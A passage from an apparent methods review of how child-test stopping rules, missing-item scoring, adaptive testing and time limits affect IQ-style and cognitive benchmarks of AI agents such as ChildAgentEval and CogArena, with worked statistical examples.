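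Under these assumptions, we can calculate how often someone would be stopped before reaching items at their own level, where they have an even chance of success. This happens to about 0.15% of people if the items are one logit apart, 2.4% if they are half a logit apart, and 32% if they are a tenth of a logit apart. When items are closely spaced, a person has dozens of chances to have a bad run on the way up.

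Wolfe and Linacre found that the bias from ending a test early was negligible on average but could be huge for individuals, and they warn against using the rule of three with closely spaced items.

The order of the items also has to suit the people taking the test. A vocabulary test may rank its words by the age at which most children learn them, but a child from another background may learn them in a different order. Chen and colleagues explain that the usual stopping rule is then too strict, because a child who fails several items in a row may still be able to answer later ones.

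### What to do about items nobody answered

Items after the stopping point usually count as wrong. He and Wolfe (2012), in *Treatment of Not-Administered Items on Individually Administered Intelligence Tests*, simulated tests with different lengths, stopping rules and scoring methods, and compared the estimated abilities with the true ones. The estimates were least accurate when items not given counted as wrong, and more accurate when those items were left out or each earned a fraction of a point.

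Leaving them out means estimating ability from the answered items alone. If *P*(*xⱼ* | *θ*) is the probability that a person of ability *θ* gives answer *xⱼ* to item *j*, the likelihood of the whole record is

*L*(*θ*) = Π *P*(*xⱼ* | *θ*)

where the product covers only the items given. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the *θ* that makes *L* largest.

The missing items can be ignored when estimating ability, even though weaker test takers are stopped sooner and He and Wolfe describe the missing answers as "nonignorable". Once the examiner has the answers up to a given point, the rule alone determines whether the test stops there. The probability of stopping, given those answers, is therefore 0 or 1 regardless of *θ*, so the stop adds nothing to the likelihood.

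Not every gap in a test record can be ignored. Mislevy and Wu (1988) point out in *Inferring Examinee Ability When Some Item Responses Are Missing* that answers may be missing for reasons the tester did or didn't intend, and that those reasons may or may not be related to ability. If a child refuses item 8 because it looks too hard, the refusal depends on something the examiner can't see, and ignoring the missing answer would probably make the child look too able.

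Leaving items out doesn't remove all the bias either. Every test stopped by the rule ends with a run of wrong answers, which lowers the estimates, especially from short tests. Wolfe says the bias is less extreme when the missing answers are treated as missing, "but it is still there".

The 12-item example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose the item difficulties are half a logit apart and centred on zero, and the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between ability and difficulty, as in the model Tan and colleagues used for children's scores.

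| Treatment of items not given | Items counted | Estimated ability (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Items 1–3 right, 11–12 wrong | 12 | 0.00 |
| Items 1–3 right, 11–12 left out | 10 | 0.09 |
| All five left out | 7 | −0.11 |

These estimates differ by at most 0.2 logits, while each has a standard error of 0.7 to 0.9. For this child, how the missing items are scored matters much less than how short the test is.

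How the test handles items that were not given matters more after an early stop. If the child had passed items 4 and 5 and then failed 6, 7 and 8, four items would not have been given. Scoring them as wrong gives an estimate of −0.55, and leaving them out gives −0.33.

Bayesian methods make the estimate less sensitive to this choice. They begin with an assumption about how ability is distributed in the population, *p*(*θ*), and combine it with the answers:

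*p*(*θ* | answers) ∝ *p*(*θ*) · *L*(*θ*)

The estimate can be the peak of this distribution (the MAP estimate) or its mean (EAP). If ability follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the two MAP estimates for the early stop are −0.36 and −0.20, so the gap shrinks from 0.22 to 0.16. In He and Wolfe's simulations, the Bayesian methods likewise tended to depend less on how missing items were treated, and to have less error. However, they pull all estimates towards the average, including those for people whose ability really is very low.

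Scoring the missing items as wrong can reasonably be defended, because examiners rarely use the raw score by itself. They look it up in a table of norms. If the children in the norm sample took the test under the same rule, they lost points in the same way, so the average loss largely cancels out. The norms don't correct for a child's unusually bad run, or for a difference in rules between the test taker and the norm sample.

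### Choosing how many failures to allow

In *Evaluating Stopping Rules for Fixed-Form Formative Assessments*, Basaraba, Yovanoff and colleagues (2020) looked for a balance between a short test and a reliable score. Their data came from 48 pupils who took an algebra test with three subtests of 10 or 11 items. Each subtest ended after three errors in a row. They used item difficulties from a pilot study with about 10,000 pupils to estimate the chance that a pupil would get the next item right.

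| Errors in a row so far | Estimated chance of passing the next item |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48–50% |
| 2 | 28–29% |
| 3 | 15–19% |

They also calculated how consistent the scores were as pupils answered more items. Consistency reached a level they considered acceptable after about eight items. They concluded that this test could stop after two errors in a row, provided the pupil had answered at least eight items.

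In a subtest of only 10 or 11 items, stopping after two errors spares a pupil no more than two or three items. The pupil would also have had a more than one in four chance of getting the next item right. On the third subtest, pupils who had just made two errors got the next item right 46% of the time, so two errors were a poor reason to stop. That figure is uncertain because it comes from so few pupils. Basaraba and colleagues present their study as a demonstration of the method and don't recommend a two-error rule for other tests.

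Chen and colleagues had a larger sample of 209 six-year-olds, who took the Norwegian version of a picture vocabulary test. The child hears a word and picks one of four pictures. The 144 items come in 12 blocks of 12, and the test ends after a block with eight or more errors. The researchers used the finished records to work out where a stricter rule would have ended each test and what the child would have scored.

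| Errors in a block that end the test | Median number of items | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (the official rule) | 108 | Average score of 73 |
| 7 | 84 | Average of 69, with a largest loss of 30 points |
| 5 | 72 | Average of 62, with a median loss of 10 points |
| 4 | 72 | Median loss of 15 points, with a largest loss of 39 |

Lowering the limit from eight errors to seven left 60% of the scores unchanged, but one child's score fell by 58 percentile ranks. One error can matter this much because many children make close to the limit of errors in several blocks. A child who knows half of the words in a block has a 19% chance of making at least eight errors and a 39% chance of making at least seven.

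The true losses may be larger than the table shows, because the official rule had already ended most of these tests and nobody knows how the children would have done on the words they never heard. Measuring that would require a sample of children who answered every item, which Chen and colleagues want publishers to collect.

They recommend plotting accuracy against test length for each possible rule, then choosing one that suits the test's purpose. For a diagnosis, even one child losing 30 points is too many. In a screening programme, where a low score only leads to further assessment, a school might accept some false alarms to save time. If it wanted fewer than 10% false alarms, it could stop testing six-year-olds after seven errors and four-year-olds after six.

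Published manuals seldom explain their choice in this way, but the WISC-V manual gives three criteria. The rule had to leave the ranking of children almost unchanged (a correlation of at least 0.98), alter fewer than 5% of raw scores, and change the average raw score by no more than two points. These criteria are sensible for a whole group, but a rule could meet all of them and still lower a few children's scores by many points.

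A computer can avoid counting failures altogether. In an adaptive test, the program estimates the person's ability after each answer, chooses an item of about the right difficulty, and stops when the standard error is small enough. In the model used above, the standard error is

SE(*θ*) = 1 / √( Σ *Pⱼ*(1 − *Pⱼ*) )

where *Pⱼ* is the chance of a right answer on item *j*. An item contributes most, 0.25, when that chance is one half. To bring the standard error down to 0.5 logits, the program would need at least 16 perfectly matched items, more than the whole subtest in the example contains.

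## What happens when these rules are applied to AI agents

In ChildAgentEval, a finite-state machine runs each of the ten subtests and applies the start, reversal and discontinuation rules. The machine is a program that is always in one of a limited number of states, such as "show item 5" or "end the subtest", and moves between them by fixed rules. The age the agent is imitating determines the first item. If the agent fails the first two items at a higher start point, the program goes back to easier ones. After a preset number of scores of zero in a row, it ends the subtest.

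Shen and colleagues call this the standard procedure, but their description differs from it on one point and leaves others open.

| | Wechsler procedure | ChildAgentEval |
|---|---|---|
| When to go back | After less than full marks on either of the first two items | After failure on the first two items |
| Points for skipped items | Full credit after two full-mark answers | No information |
| When to stop | After a number of zeros that depends on the subtest | After a preset number, with no figures for any subtest |

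If an agent gets only one of the first two items right, a psychologist would go back to easier items, but the program as described would continue.

Shen and colleagues also don't report how often either rule took effect, or what the agents would have scored without the rules. A full run took about an hour, and they say the time varied partly with how many items the agent saw before the discontinuation rule ended a subtest. The rule therefore ended some subtests, but readers can't tell which ones.

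### Clues in the published scores

In the Comprehension subtest, the agent explains everyday rules and earns 0, 1 or 2 points for each answer. The scores below are from the condition in which the prompt specified only an age.

| Model | Age 7 | Age 10 | Age 13 | Age 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 90% | 81% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 90% | 81% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 88% | 86% | 81% |
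| Qwen3.6-Plus | 81% | 50% | 2% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 7% | 60% | 14% | 7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 7% | 12% | 12% |

The percentages are consistent with a maximum of 42 points. GPT-5.4 and Flash-Lite would then have scored 42 points at age 7, 38 at age 10, and 34 at ages 13 and 16. Each drop of four points equals two full-mark answers. Hard items are unlikely to be the reason, because both models got everything right at age 7. More likely, the agent started two items later at age 10 and four items later at ages 13 and 16, and the program gave no points for the skipped items, which a psychologist would have credited.

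Two results complicate this explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86% at age 13, above the apparent ceiling of 81%. It may have failed the first two items, gone back, and earned points on easy items that the other two models were never given, in which case a bad start raised its score. Qwen3.6-Plus scored 100% on Similarities at age 16, so that subtest must either credit skipped items or have given the agent every item.

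If an agent doesn't get the credit on Comprehension, it can earn fewer points when it imitates an older child. That would be one reason naming an older age didn't raise the scores. It would also make the verbal IQ scores at the older ages too low, because the norms come from children who did get the credit.

The discontinuation rule may explain the very low scores, though this is only a hypothesis. Of the 48 Comprehension scores across both conditions, 19 are 14% or lower, 25 are 76% or higher, and only four lie in between. This split supports the hypothesis because we would expect it if a run of zeros ended some subtests after a few items while others continued to the end.

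Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma scored between 4% and 10% on Vocabulary in all 16 of their runs, but between 61% and 100% on Similarities. A model that can explain how two things are alike surely knows more than a few words. On Block Design, 26 of the 48 scores are exactly 9%, which fits three points out of 33 or 34. An agent could get three points by solving three items and then failing several in a row, or partly through credit for skipped items.

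The hypothesis could also explain part of Gemini 3.1 Pro's jump in Vocabulary from 12% at age 7 to 79% at age 10. The program marks the early Vocabulary items by exact keyword match, so a correct answer that uses different words gets zero. An agent that imitates a seven-year-old starts at an earlier item and probably gets more of these items, and a few zeros in a row would end the subtest before the agent reached the questions that human raters mark. However, keyword matching doesn't explain why GPT-5.4 scored 93% at age 7, or why Gemini's score fell to 24% at age 16.

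Qwen3.5-27B's results on Picture Concepts suggest that the test procedure affects scores. The model scored 36%, 61%, 29% and 57% at the four ages. It scored exactly the same with the detailed age limits, although those limits cut its Digit Span score at the youngest age from 100% to 53%. Unless someone copied the figures from one table row to another, the differences between ages probably come from something tied to the target age, such as the start point, the choice of items or when the subtest stopped. Shen and colleagues store every answer and page change, so listing the last item each agent saw would settle most of these questions.

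### Why rules made for children may not suit agents

A discontinuation rule works best when the items get steadily harder for the person taking the test. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated how hard the questions in six datasets are for language models, using the results of more than 4,000 models on each. They compared these estimates with human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. Most correlations were weak, and some were negative. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models on GSM8K, but −0.08 on the harder problems in MATH.

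School grade shows when pupils learn a topic, not how many of them answer a question correctly, so these results may overstate the mismatch. *The Shared Word* (2026) instead used people's actual performance on 200 Dutch word puzzles, with three human judgments for each. Aya Expanse 32B, an open model, solved 18% of the puzzles all three people had missed and 47% of those all three had got right. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, solved 72.5% of the puzzles all three had missed. This fits the weak link that Tan and colleagues found between what is hard for children and what is hard for models.

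An item order based on children's results is therefore only a weak guide to difficulty for models. As the earlier ten-item example showed, a test-taker loses far more points to a stopping rule when the items don't get steadily harder, so an agent is likely to lose more than a child would.

Agents also don't get tired or discouraged, which leaves only time, money and lucky guesses as reasons to stop.

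Failures in a browser are also more likely to come in groups. Suppose an agent could solve all 20 items of a subtest, but items 6 to 8 use a menu that doesn't register its clicks. The agent scores 5 if three zeros in a row end the subtest, and 17 if the program gives every item. A child sitting opposite a psychologist can get around a problem like this by pointing at the answer or asking for help.

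An agent's earlier answers usually stay in its input too, so if it misunderstands the answer format on item 4, it can easily copy the mistake on item 5. A reversal can help the agent, because the easier items remain in the input as worked examples when it returns to the harder ones.

Fernandez and colleagues measured how much agents repeat themselves in CogArena, using the correlation *r* between each response and the next. The typical value was close to zero, but in one test in ten it was about 0.75 or higher. It was above 0.3 in 23.5% of the tests, compared with 1.6% for a script that pressed random keys.

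A simple model shows what this could do to a discontinuation rule. If an agent fails a share *q* of the items, and each result depends only on the one before, then

*P*(failure after a failure) = *q* + *r*(1 − *q*)

For an agent that fails half of the items, the chance that a failure is followed by another is 50% when *r* is 0 and 87.5% when *r* is 0.75. The chance that it is followed by two more rises from 25% to 77%. Nobody has published a value of *r* for ChildAgentEval, and many CogArena responses are choices with no right answer, so these figures only illustrate how large the effect could be.

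### Four ways for a run to end

An agent can also score very low when no discontinuation rule ended its run. CogArena has no such rule, so the 233 of its 400 sessions that failed at least one completion check did so for other reasons.

| What ended the run | CogArena sessions | What it may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| A discontinuation rule | None | The items had become too hard, if their order suits the agent |
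| The agent declared the task finished | 191 | The agent misjudged how far it had got |
| Time or steps ran out | 31 | The agent or its servers were slow, or it wasted steps |
| The harness gave up after ten failed actions in a row | 11 | The model and the harness didn't work well together |

In 82% of the incomplete sessions, the agent stopped before the experiment ended. This hardly ever happens with a child, because a psychologist asks the next question. The ten-failure limit resembles a discontinuation rule, but instead of wrong answers it counts actions that the harness couldn't carry out. In ChildAgentEval, the same problem might appear as a run of zeros.

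What a tester can do about missing answers depends on why the test ended. If a rule stopped it, the tester can leave those answers out when estimating ability, for the reason given earlier. If the agent stopped by itself, it may have done so because the next screen looked difficult or because it mistook the end of a block for the end of the experiment. Leaving out the missing answers could then overestimate the agent's ability, and counting them as wrong could underestimate it.

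Qwen3-VL-235B's score and rank depended on which sessions were counted. It averaged 26.4 points over all its sessions, last of the four models, but 48.3 over the 41 sessions with enough data, which put it third, ahead of GPT-5.4 nano. None of those 41 sessions came from the experiments on risky choice, moral dilemmas or picture recognition, so the higher average covers a different mix of tasks than the other models faced, which may have been easier or harder.

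### Patterns that nobody could test

CogArena's 400 sessions involved 1,560 checks for human patterns. In 497 of these checks (32%), the session didn't provide enough data, usually because it ended early or the agent gave the same answer throughout. CogArena leaves these checks out of the session's average. If ChildAgentEval follows the usual Wechsler scoring, it gives zero for items after the stopping point.

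It makes sense to leave out cases where an effect couldn't be measured, because the effect may still exist. In one of the games, the opponent copies the agent's previous move. An agent that always cooperates therefore never meets an uncooperative opponent, and its data can't show whether it would have retaliated. Only one of the 40 sessions allowed a test of this.

When patterns that can't be tested are left out, a few patterns can decide the score. If an experiment has five equally important patterns and only two can be tested, an agent that shows both gets full marks, whereas counting the other three as zero would give it 40%. Fernandez and colleagues limit this problem by reporting a separate average for sessions with enough data. They give zero to the 83 sessions in which they could test nothing. On the leaderboard, a task without scores also counts as zero, so a model can't improve its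 average by abandoning tasks it does badly on.

They also correct for repeated behaviour. If an agent gets into the habit of pressing the left key, 100 key presses contain less information than 100 independent decisions. For 19 of the 39 patterns, they replace the number of trials *n* with a smaller effective number:

*n*_eff = *n*(1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*)

With 100 trials and *r* = 0.75, this gives 100 × 0.25/1.75 ≈ 14 independent trials. Suppose an agent makes the expected choice in 65 of 100 trials, where chance would give 50. If all 100 trials were independent, a result at least this good would happen by luck about 0.2% of the time. With 14 independent trials, a similar result (at least 9 out of 14) would happen by luck 21% of the time. The agent would then get half a mark for the pattern instead of a full one.

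The correction seems too strict. Fernandez and colleagues compared it with a method that resamples whole blocks of neighbouring trials, which keeps the repetition within each block. With resampling, 26 marks went up and none went down on the tests that use the formula. Using resampling for every pattern changed 5.5% of the marks but left the ranking of the models the same. Both methods can also count learning as repetition, since an agent that is wrong for the first half of a task and right for the second half also has long runs of similar answers.

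### Giving every item

The simplest remedy is to give the agent every item and apply the discontinuation rule afterwards. The tester can then report the score with and without the rule, and the difference is the number of points lost because of the rule. The tester can also try different limits, or count only the zeros that came from a wrong answer.

*CWE-bench* (2026), a computer-security benchmark, used the first part of this approach. Each agent attempted all 250 tasks four times, and the researchers then fitted a statistical model of agent ability and task difficulty. The model ranked the agents in the same order as their plain success rates, but it also placed agents and tasks on one scale. Even the strongest agent had a predicted success rate below 50% on 66 of the tasks. Stopping after a few failures would have left out some of the tasks that are most useful for measuring the best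 agents.

Giving an agent every item is practical for short questions like ChildAgentEval's, which would probably add less than an hour to a run. It costs much more when each item is a long task. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists costs of $715 to $935, depending on the model, for one pass through the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and up to $2,270 for a version with images.

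One proposed stopping rule is based on data from agents rather than borrowed from tests for children. It uses two small programs trained on earlier agents' runs on the same benchmark. One estimates the chance that the current attempt will succeed, and the other estimates the chance that it will fail. When either estimate is high enough, the attempt ends and the predicted result is recorded as the score. In one example, an agent fixed a bug at step 23 but kept testing until step 45, so stopping after the fix would have saved about half of the steps.

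On three benchmarks, this rule saved 13% to 26% of the steps. Its predictions were right 89% to 97% of the time, and it changed an agent's success rate by one or two percentage points on average. Unlike the error of ChildAgentEval's rule, its error has been measured. The main risk is that it ends an attempt that looks hopeless just before the agent recovers, which would bias a test of whether agents correct their own mistakes. Shi and colleagues always tested the rule on agents that weren't used to train it, but a new kind of agent may recover more often than older ones did.

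### Separating interface failures from wrong answers

Testers can also keep failed actions out of the count of consecutive zeros. If the page never received an answer, the program could record "no response", offer the item again, and count a zero only when the agent submits a wrong answer. ChildAgentEval's logs already contain most of the information needed for this, and Shen and colleagues say they can distinguish reasoning errors from interface failures, although they don't publish the numbers.

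This takes little computing time but some human judgement. A log shows that the agent selected block 7, but not whether it reasoned badly or misread the label. The tester also has to limit retries and should report the failures separately, because they matter to anyone who wants to use the agent on real websites.

### Reordering the items

If an order that suits children doesn't suit models, testers can sort the items by how often models fail them. An order based on some models can also work for others. Kordi and colleagues found that the accuracy of newer Qwen3 models fell steadily across questions sorted this way, even though those models weren't used in the sorting.

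The method needs results from a range of agents before the test is ready. It also makes the human norms unusable, since children took the items in a different order. The new order may change over time or with a different harness. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) points out that estimates of a task's difficulty for agents can also reflect strict marking, noise or whether the task is possible at all, and that estimates of an agent's ability can reflect its tools. For example, an item that agents failed because of a faulty menu would move to the end of the test as if it required difficult reasoning.

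### Adaptive testing

Adaptive testing avoids a fixed order by choosing each item according to the previous answers. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, built such a test, ATLAS, for static benchmarks. They used answers from more than 3,000 models to estimate three properties of each question, which give the chance that a model of ability *θ* answers correctly:

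*P*(correct) = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones, and *c* is the chance that a very weak model gets it right. This approach is called item response theory.

ATLAS begins with a question of average difficulty. It then picks each question at random from the five that would add most to the ability estimate. The test lasts between 30 and 500 questions, depending on how soon the estimate is precise enough. A run of wrong answers leads to easier questions instead of ending the test.

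On five benchmarks, ATLAS needed an average of 30 to 89 questions. For HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, it used 41 of 5,600. Its ability estimates differed from those based on all the questions by an average of 0.157, on a scale where most models lie between −3 and 3. Li and colleagues also report that 23% to 31% of the models moved by more than ten places compared with a ranking by accuracy. Ten places is a small move among 3,000 models, because many of them are nearly tied.

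The evidence for agents is less encouraging. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, tried adaptive testing on SWE-bench Verified. They gave the model and the harness separate abilities, *θ*ₘ and *θ*ₛ, which add up:

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ*ₘ + *θ*ₛ − *b*)))

Results for the same model in other harnesses, and for the same harness with other models, give a first estimate of how a new combination of model and harness will perform. This estimate was as accurate as one based on about ten randomly chosen tasks. By about 40 tasks, adaptive and random task selection did equally well.

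The sum also implies that a better harness is better for every model. That may be roughly true in programming, but it doesn't fit the browser results from Kapoor and colleagues, where GPT-5 did better in SeeAct than in Browser-Use, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse. Ge and colleagues themselves warn that the assumption may fail as developers train models for particular harnesses.

A shortage of agents is another problem. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures the speed of computer-use agents, predicted scores on the full OSWorld benchmark from 32 tasks. A method based on item response theory was off by 8.08 percentage points on average, while picking tasks at random from each difficulty level gave an error of 5.08 points. The theory-based method was fitted to data from only eight agents, whereas ATLAS used data from thousands of models. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) cites a similar finding,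 that simple random sampling is hard to beat for systems that researchers haven't tested before.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) suggests a simpler method of keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. For Online-Mind2Web, this leaves 95 of the 300 tasks and saves a median of $189 per agent, though that figure relies on leaderboard costs, which a logging error inflated for some runs. Rankings from the remaining tasks correlated at 0.91 to 0.94 with those from the full test, compared with an average of 0.81 for random subsets of the same size. Choosing the tasks first requires running at least five to ten agents on the full test, or about 15 for stable results.

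Testing agents on a subset of tasks works for ranking them but not for estimating their scores. Ndzomga's predictions of full Online-Mind2Web scores were worse than giving every agent the average score when the agents ran in a harness whose results hadn't been used to choose the tasks. A developer choosing between two agents could accept such errors, but they would be unacceptable in ChildAgentEval, whose IQ scores depend on the exact number of points. Shortening ChildAgentEval would also help little, since its Picture Concepts subtest appears to have 28 items, judging from its scores, which is fewer than the minimum ATLAS requires.

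## Timed tasks and the speed of the agent's software

Start, reversal and discontinuation rules determine which items an agent sees. In Coding and Symbol Search, the two speed subtests of ChildAgentEval, a time limit also restricts how many items the agent can answer. A child's score on these subtests depends mostly on how fast the child works, while an agent's score depends on the combined speed of its model, harness and servers. A provider can change the speed of its servers overnight without changing the model.

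### Three uses of a clock

| Use of time | Example | What a slow agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Speed is the ability being measured | Copy as many symbols as possible in two minutes | Points, roughly in proportion to its delay |
| Each response has a deadline | Name an ink colour within two seconds | Every trial, once its delay exceeds the deadline |
| A budget ends the run | Book a ticket within ten minutes | Nothing, unless it is slow enough to reach the limit |

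An agent that needs eight seconds for each action will copy few symbols and miss every two-second deadline, but it can finish a 20-step booking in 160 seconds, well within a ten-minute budget. The delay therefore greatly lowers its score on some timed tasks without affecting its score on others.

### Where the seconds go

Latency is the delay between a page changing and the agent's next action reaching it. It has four main parts:

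*t* = *t*_capture + *t*_network + *t*_model + *t*_action

At each step, an agent spends time capturing the page, exchanging data with the provider (including any wait in a queue), running the model and carrying out the action. Even a click can be slow, because Playwright waits for a button to stop moving before clicking it.

The model's own time splits further:

*t*_model = *t*_read + *n*/*r*

Here *n* is the number of tokens the model writes and *r* is how many it writes per second. A reply of 300 tokens takes six seconds at 50 tokens per second and three seconds at 100. The rate depends on the provider's hardware and how busy it is. The length of the reply depends on the model, its settings and the harness, which may require the model to explain its reasoning before every action. Reading time also depends on the harness, which sets the page format. In the comparison of page formats by Enomoto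 and colleagues, the full page code was more than eight times as long as the accessibility tree.

Of these quantities, the length of the reply comes closest to measuring the model itself, while the others mostly measure the equipment around it.

### 15, 30 or 75 entries

Suppose a page shows a key that pairs digits with symbols, and below it a long row of digits. The agent has 120 seconds to enter the matching symbols. It never makes a mistake, and each model call takes eight seconds. If *k* is the number of entries per call, then

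entries = *k* · 120/*t*

To see the effect on a score based on norms, suppose also that children of the target age average 50 entries with a standard deviation of 10. All of these numbers are invented.

| Setup | Entries | Distance from the average child |
|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds per call, one entry per call | 15 | −3.5 standard deviations |
| 4 seconds per call, one entry per call | 30 | −2.0 |
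| 8 seconds per call, five entries per call | 75 | +2.5 |

The model has the same knowledge and makes the same decisions in all three rows. A faster server or a different harness setting is enough to move its result from far below the average child's to far above it.

The total of 75 is correct only if the extra entries take no time to type. If typing an entry takes 0.2 of the eight seconds, a call with five entries lasts 8.8 seconds and the total falls to 65. Sending several entries at once also works only if the page shows several digits at once. On a page that shows one digit at a time, the agent would have to answer items it hadn't seen, so the page's layout also affects the speed score.

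### ChildAgentEval's speed scores

In the Coding task, the agent gets a point for each correct operation within the time limit. Shen and colleagues don't give the limit in seconds. Across their 48 runs, agents earned between 0% and 29% of the available points. The combined index for processing speed ranged from 45 to 79, compared with 100 for the average child.

In the main text, Shen and colleagues interpret these results as a lasting weakness in fast work with visual symbols. In an appendix, they suggest that the structure of the neural network fixes a model's processing speed. But they list as a limitation that the timed tasks measure "overall pipeline efficiency", which includes the model's computing time, connection delays to the provider and the work of the harness, and that they can't fully separate these delays from cognitive speed. The timed tasks do measure the whole pipeline, which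 weakens the other two interpretations.

The two Gemini models' scores give some indication of how much delay matters. When the prompt specified only an age, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 77% on Picture Concepts and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model that Google builds for speed, averaged 16%. On Coding, Flash-Lite averaged 20% and Pro only 5%. This would be expected if the number of entries depended more on quick replies than on strong reasoning. Symbol Search fits this explanation less well, because the two models' speed indexes, which combine Coding and Symbol Search, were about equal on average.

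Delay may not be the only cause of low scores. Qwen3.5-27B never scored above 3% on Coding, which could be because it was very slow, made many errors, or had trouble with the page. The number of entries it attempted would help to separate these causes, because a slow agent attempts few entries, while a confused one gets many wrong.

The norms also distort the results. Children get faster as they grow up, so the same amount of work gives an older child a lower index. An agent whose speed doesn't depend on its assigned age will seem to fall further behind as that age rises. When told it was seven, Gemma-4-31B scored 13% on Coding and 5% on Symbol Search, which gave an index of 52. When told it was 13, it scored 12% and 10%, and its index fell to 45.

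The detailed age limits can't fix this, because the agents were already slower than the children they imitated. GPT-5.4's speed index averaged 66 without the limits and 61 with them. The limits also restrict how much the youngest agents may reason, which should shorten their replies and could make a "seven-year-old" faster than a "sixteen-year-old".

Shen and colleagues keep the time limits because they consider the limits part of what the subtests measure. That is true for children, and psychologists include speed in an intelligence test partly because children who work quickly also tend to do well on the other parts. Nobody has shown that link in agents, and in this study several agents had perfect memory scores and the lowest possible speed index.

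### CogArena's opposite choice

In CogArena, Fernandez and colleagues removed the response deadlines so that a slow reply could not count as a missed trial, but the page still recorded response times. Agents took up to about ten times as long as people on most tasks, and about 12 times as long on the moving-dots task. Fernandez and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the wait for the model to process a screenshot and produce an action. They conclude that comparing these times with human ones would measure "how fast the model is served rather than how it decides", and they give no points for absolute speed.

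Some measures in an earlier version of the scoring rewarded speed, and the script that presses random keys did well on them because it answered instantly. That is a good argument against using raw speed as a sign of ability.

Two experiments, the repeated games and the memory task for pairs, still count the share of missed deadlines as one of their accuracy measures, although no agent could miss one. Every session therefore beat the human target on that measure. Under the scoring formula, this adds at least 3.5 of 100 points in the games and 4.4 in the memory task. It slightly inflates every agent's score but doesn't change the ranking.

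### Relative speed within a session

Fernandez and colleagues score relative speed instead. An agent that is slow on every trial can still be faster on easy trials than on hard ones, as people are. Seven of CogArena's human patterns concern such differences in speed, and agents showed these patterns in 30 of the 217 cases with enough data.

The published counts reveal more when grouped by what should make a response faster.

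| What should speed up the response | Agents | Random script |
|---|---|---|
| An easier trial: clearer motion, a bigger gap between two gambles, a closer link between two words | 2 of 74 | 3 of 30 |
| Practice: later clicks, rounds, harvests or emails | 28 of 143 | 2 of 40 |

Agents sometimes sped up with practice, and they did so more often than the script. They almost never responded faster on easier trials. Of the 74 cases in the first row, 21 used moving dots, whose motion the agents couldn't see in a single screenshot. Even without those cases, agents responded faster on easier trials in only 2 of 53.

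It would be a mistake to conclude that easy and hard decisions take these models equally long. Fernandez and colleagues point out that the agents' response times did vary within sessions, with a standard deviation between 27% and 58% of the mean. This rules out a fixed response rate, but the variation could come from busy servers, and it could hide a real effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *δ* between two kinds of trial, a tester needs about

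*n* = 12.4 · (*σ*/*δ*)²

trials of each kind, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the response times (for a one-sided test at the 5% level). Suppose an agent takes ten seconds on average, with a standard deviation of four. A difference of a tenth of a second would then require about 20,000 trials of each kind, and even a full second would require about 200. No CogArena experiment has more than 200 trials in total. The test could detect an agent that reasons much longer on hard trials, but not the small differences that psychologists measure in people.

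The harness also affects relative speed. If an agent sends five harvest actions in one model call, the first takes the full delay and the next four take almost none, regardless of what the agent was thinking. Some of the apparent gains from practice might come from agents sending more actions per call once they settled into a routine. It should be possible to check this in the logs.

Slow responses could still help researchers detect AI agents in online studies, as Fernandez and colleagues suggest. This will probably work only while agents are slower than people, because a fast agent can wait before it answers.

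### What is lost without the deadline

Some experiments are difficult because they have a deadline. With unlimited time for the Stroop task, people could check each answer and make almost no mistakes. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off, and many tasks work only because a deadline makes people answer fast enough to make some errors.

An agent without a deadline faces no such pressure. It can write several hundred tokens about the colour before it presses a key, so a perfect score would show little more than the written version of the task does. Restoring the two-second limit wouldn't fix the test for an agent that needs eight seconds to respond, because it would miss every trial, and its score of zero wouldn't measure its ability to suppress the habit of reading.

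A possible compromise is to limit how many tokens the model may write before it answers. This constrains the decision itself and doesn't depend on server speed. It is unclear whether a limit of, say, 20 tokens affects a model the way a two-second limit affects a person, but testers could try several limits and see whether errors rise first on the trials where word and colour disagree.

Removing the response deadline leaves other time limits in place. An agent whose steps take longer than two seconds may capture the screen before CogArena's moving dots appear or after they disappear.

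### Pages that run in real time

Speed was already part of the early browser tests. Shi and colleagues designed MiniWoB in 2017 for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In the extended version, *MiniWoB++*, the reward falls over time. According to a comment in the example code, a correct click after two seconds should earn about 0.8. If the reward starts at 1 and falls at a constant rate, it reaches zero after ten seconds. An agent that needs eight seconds per click would then earn 0.2 on a one-click task and nothing on a two-click task.

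A reward that falls over time makes sense for training a small program that runs next to the browser, because it discourages wasted actions. The same formula would mostly measure the delay in responses if it were applied to a large model on a distant server.

*WebGames* (Thomas, Chan and colleagues, 2025) includes tasks in which the page keeps moving while the agent decides, such as copies of arcade games and obstacle courses. Most of its more than 50 challenges are not in real time. Twenty people recruited online completed 95.7% of the challenges, while GPT-4o completed 41.2% and Proxy, an agent made by the company behind *WebGames*, completed 43.1%. A later version has 150 challenges and makes "Real-Time Responsiveness" one of five areas. The best agent tested on it scored 48%. These results are for models from 2025 or earlier, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, so they are weak evidence about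 current agents.

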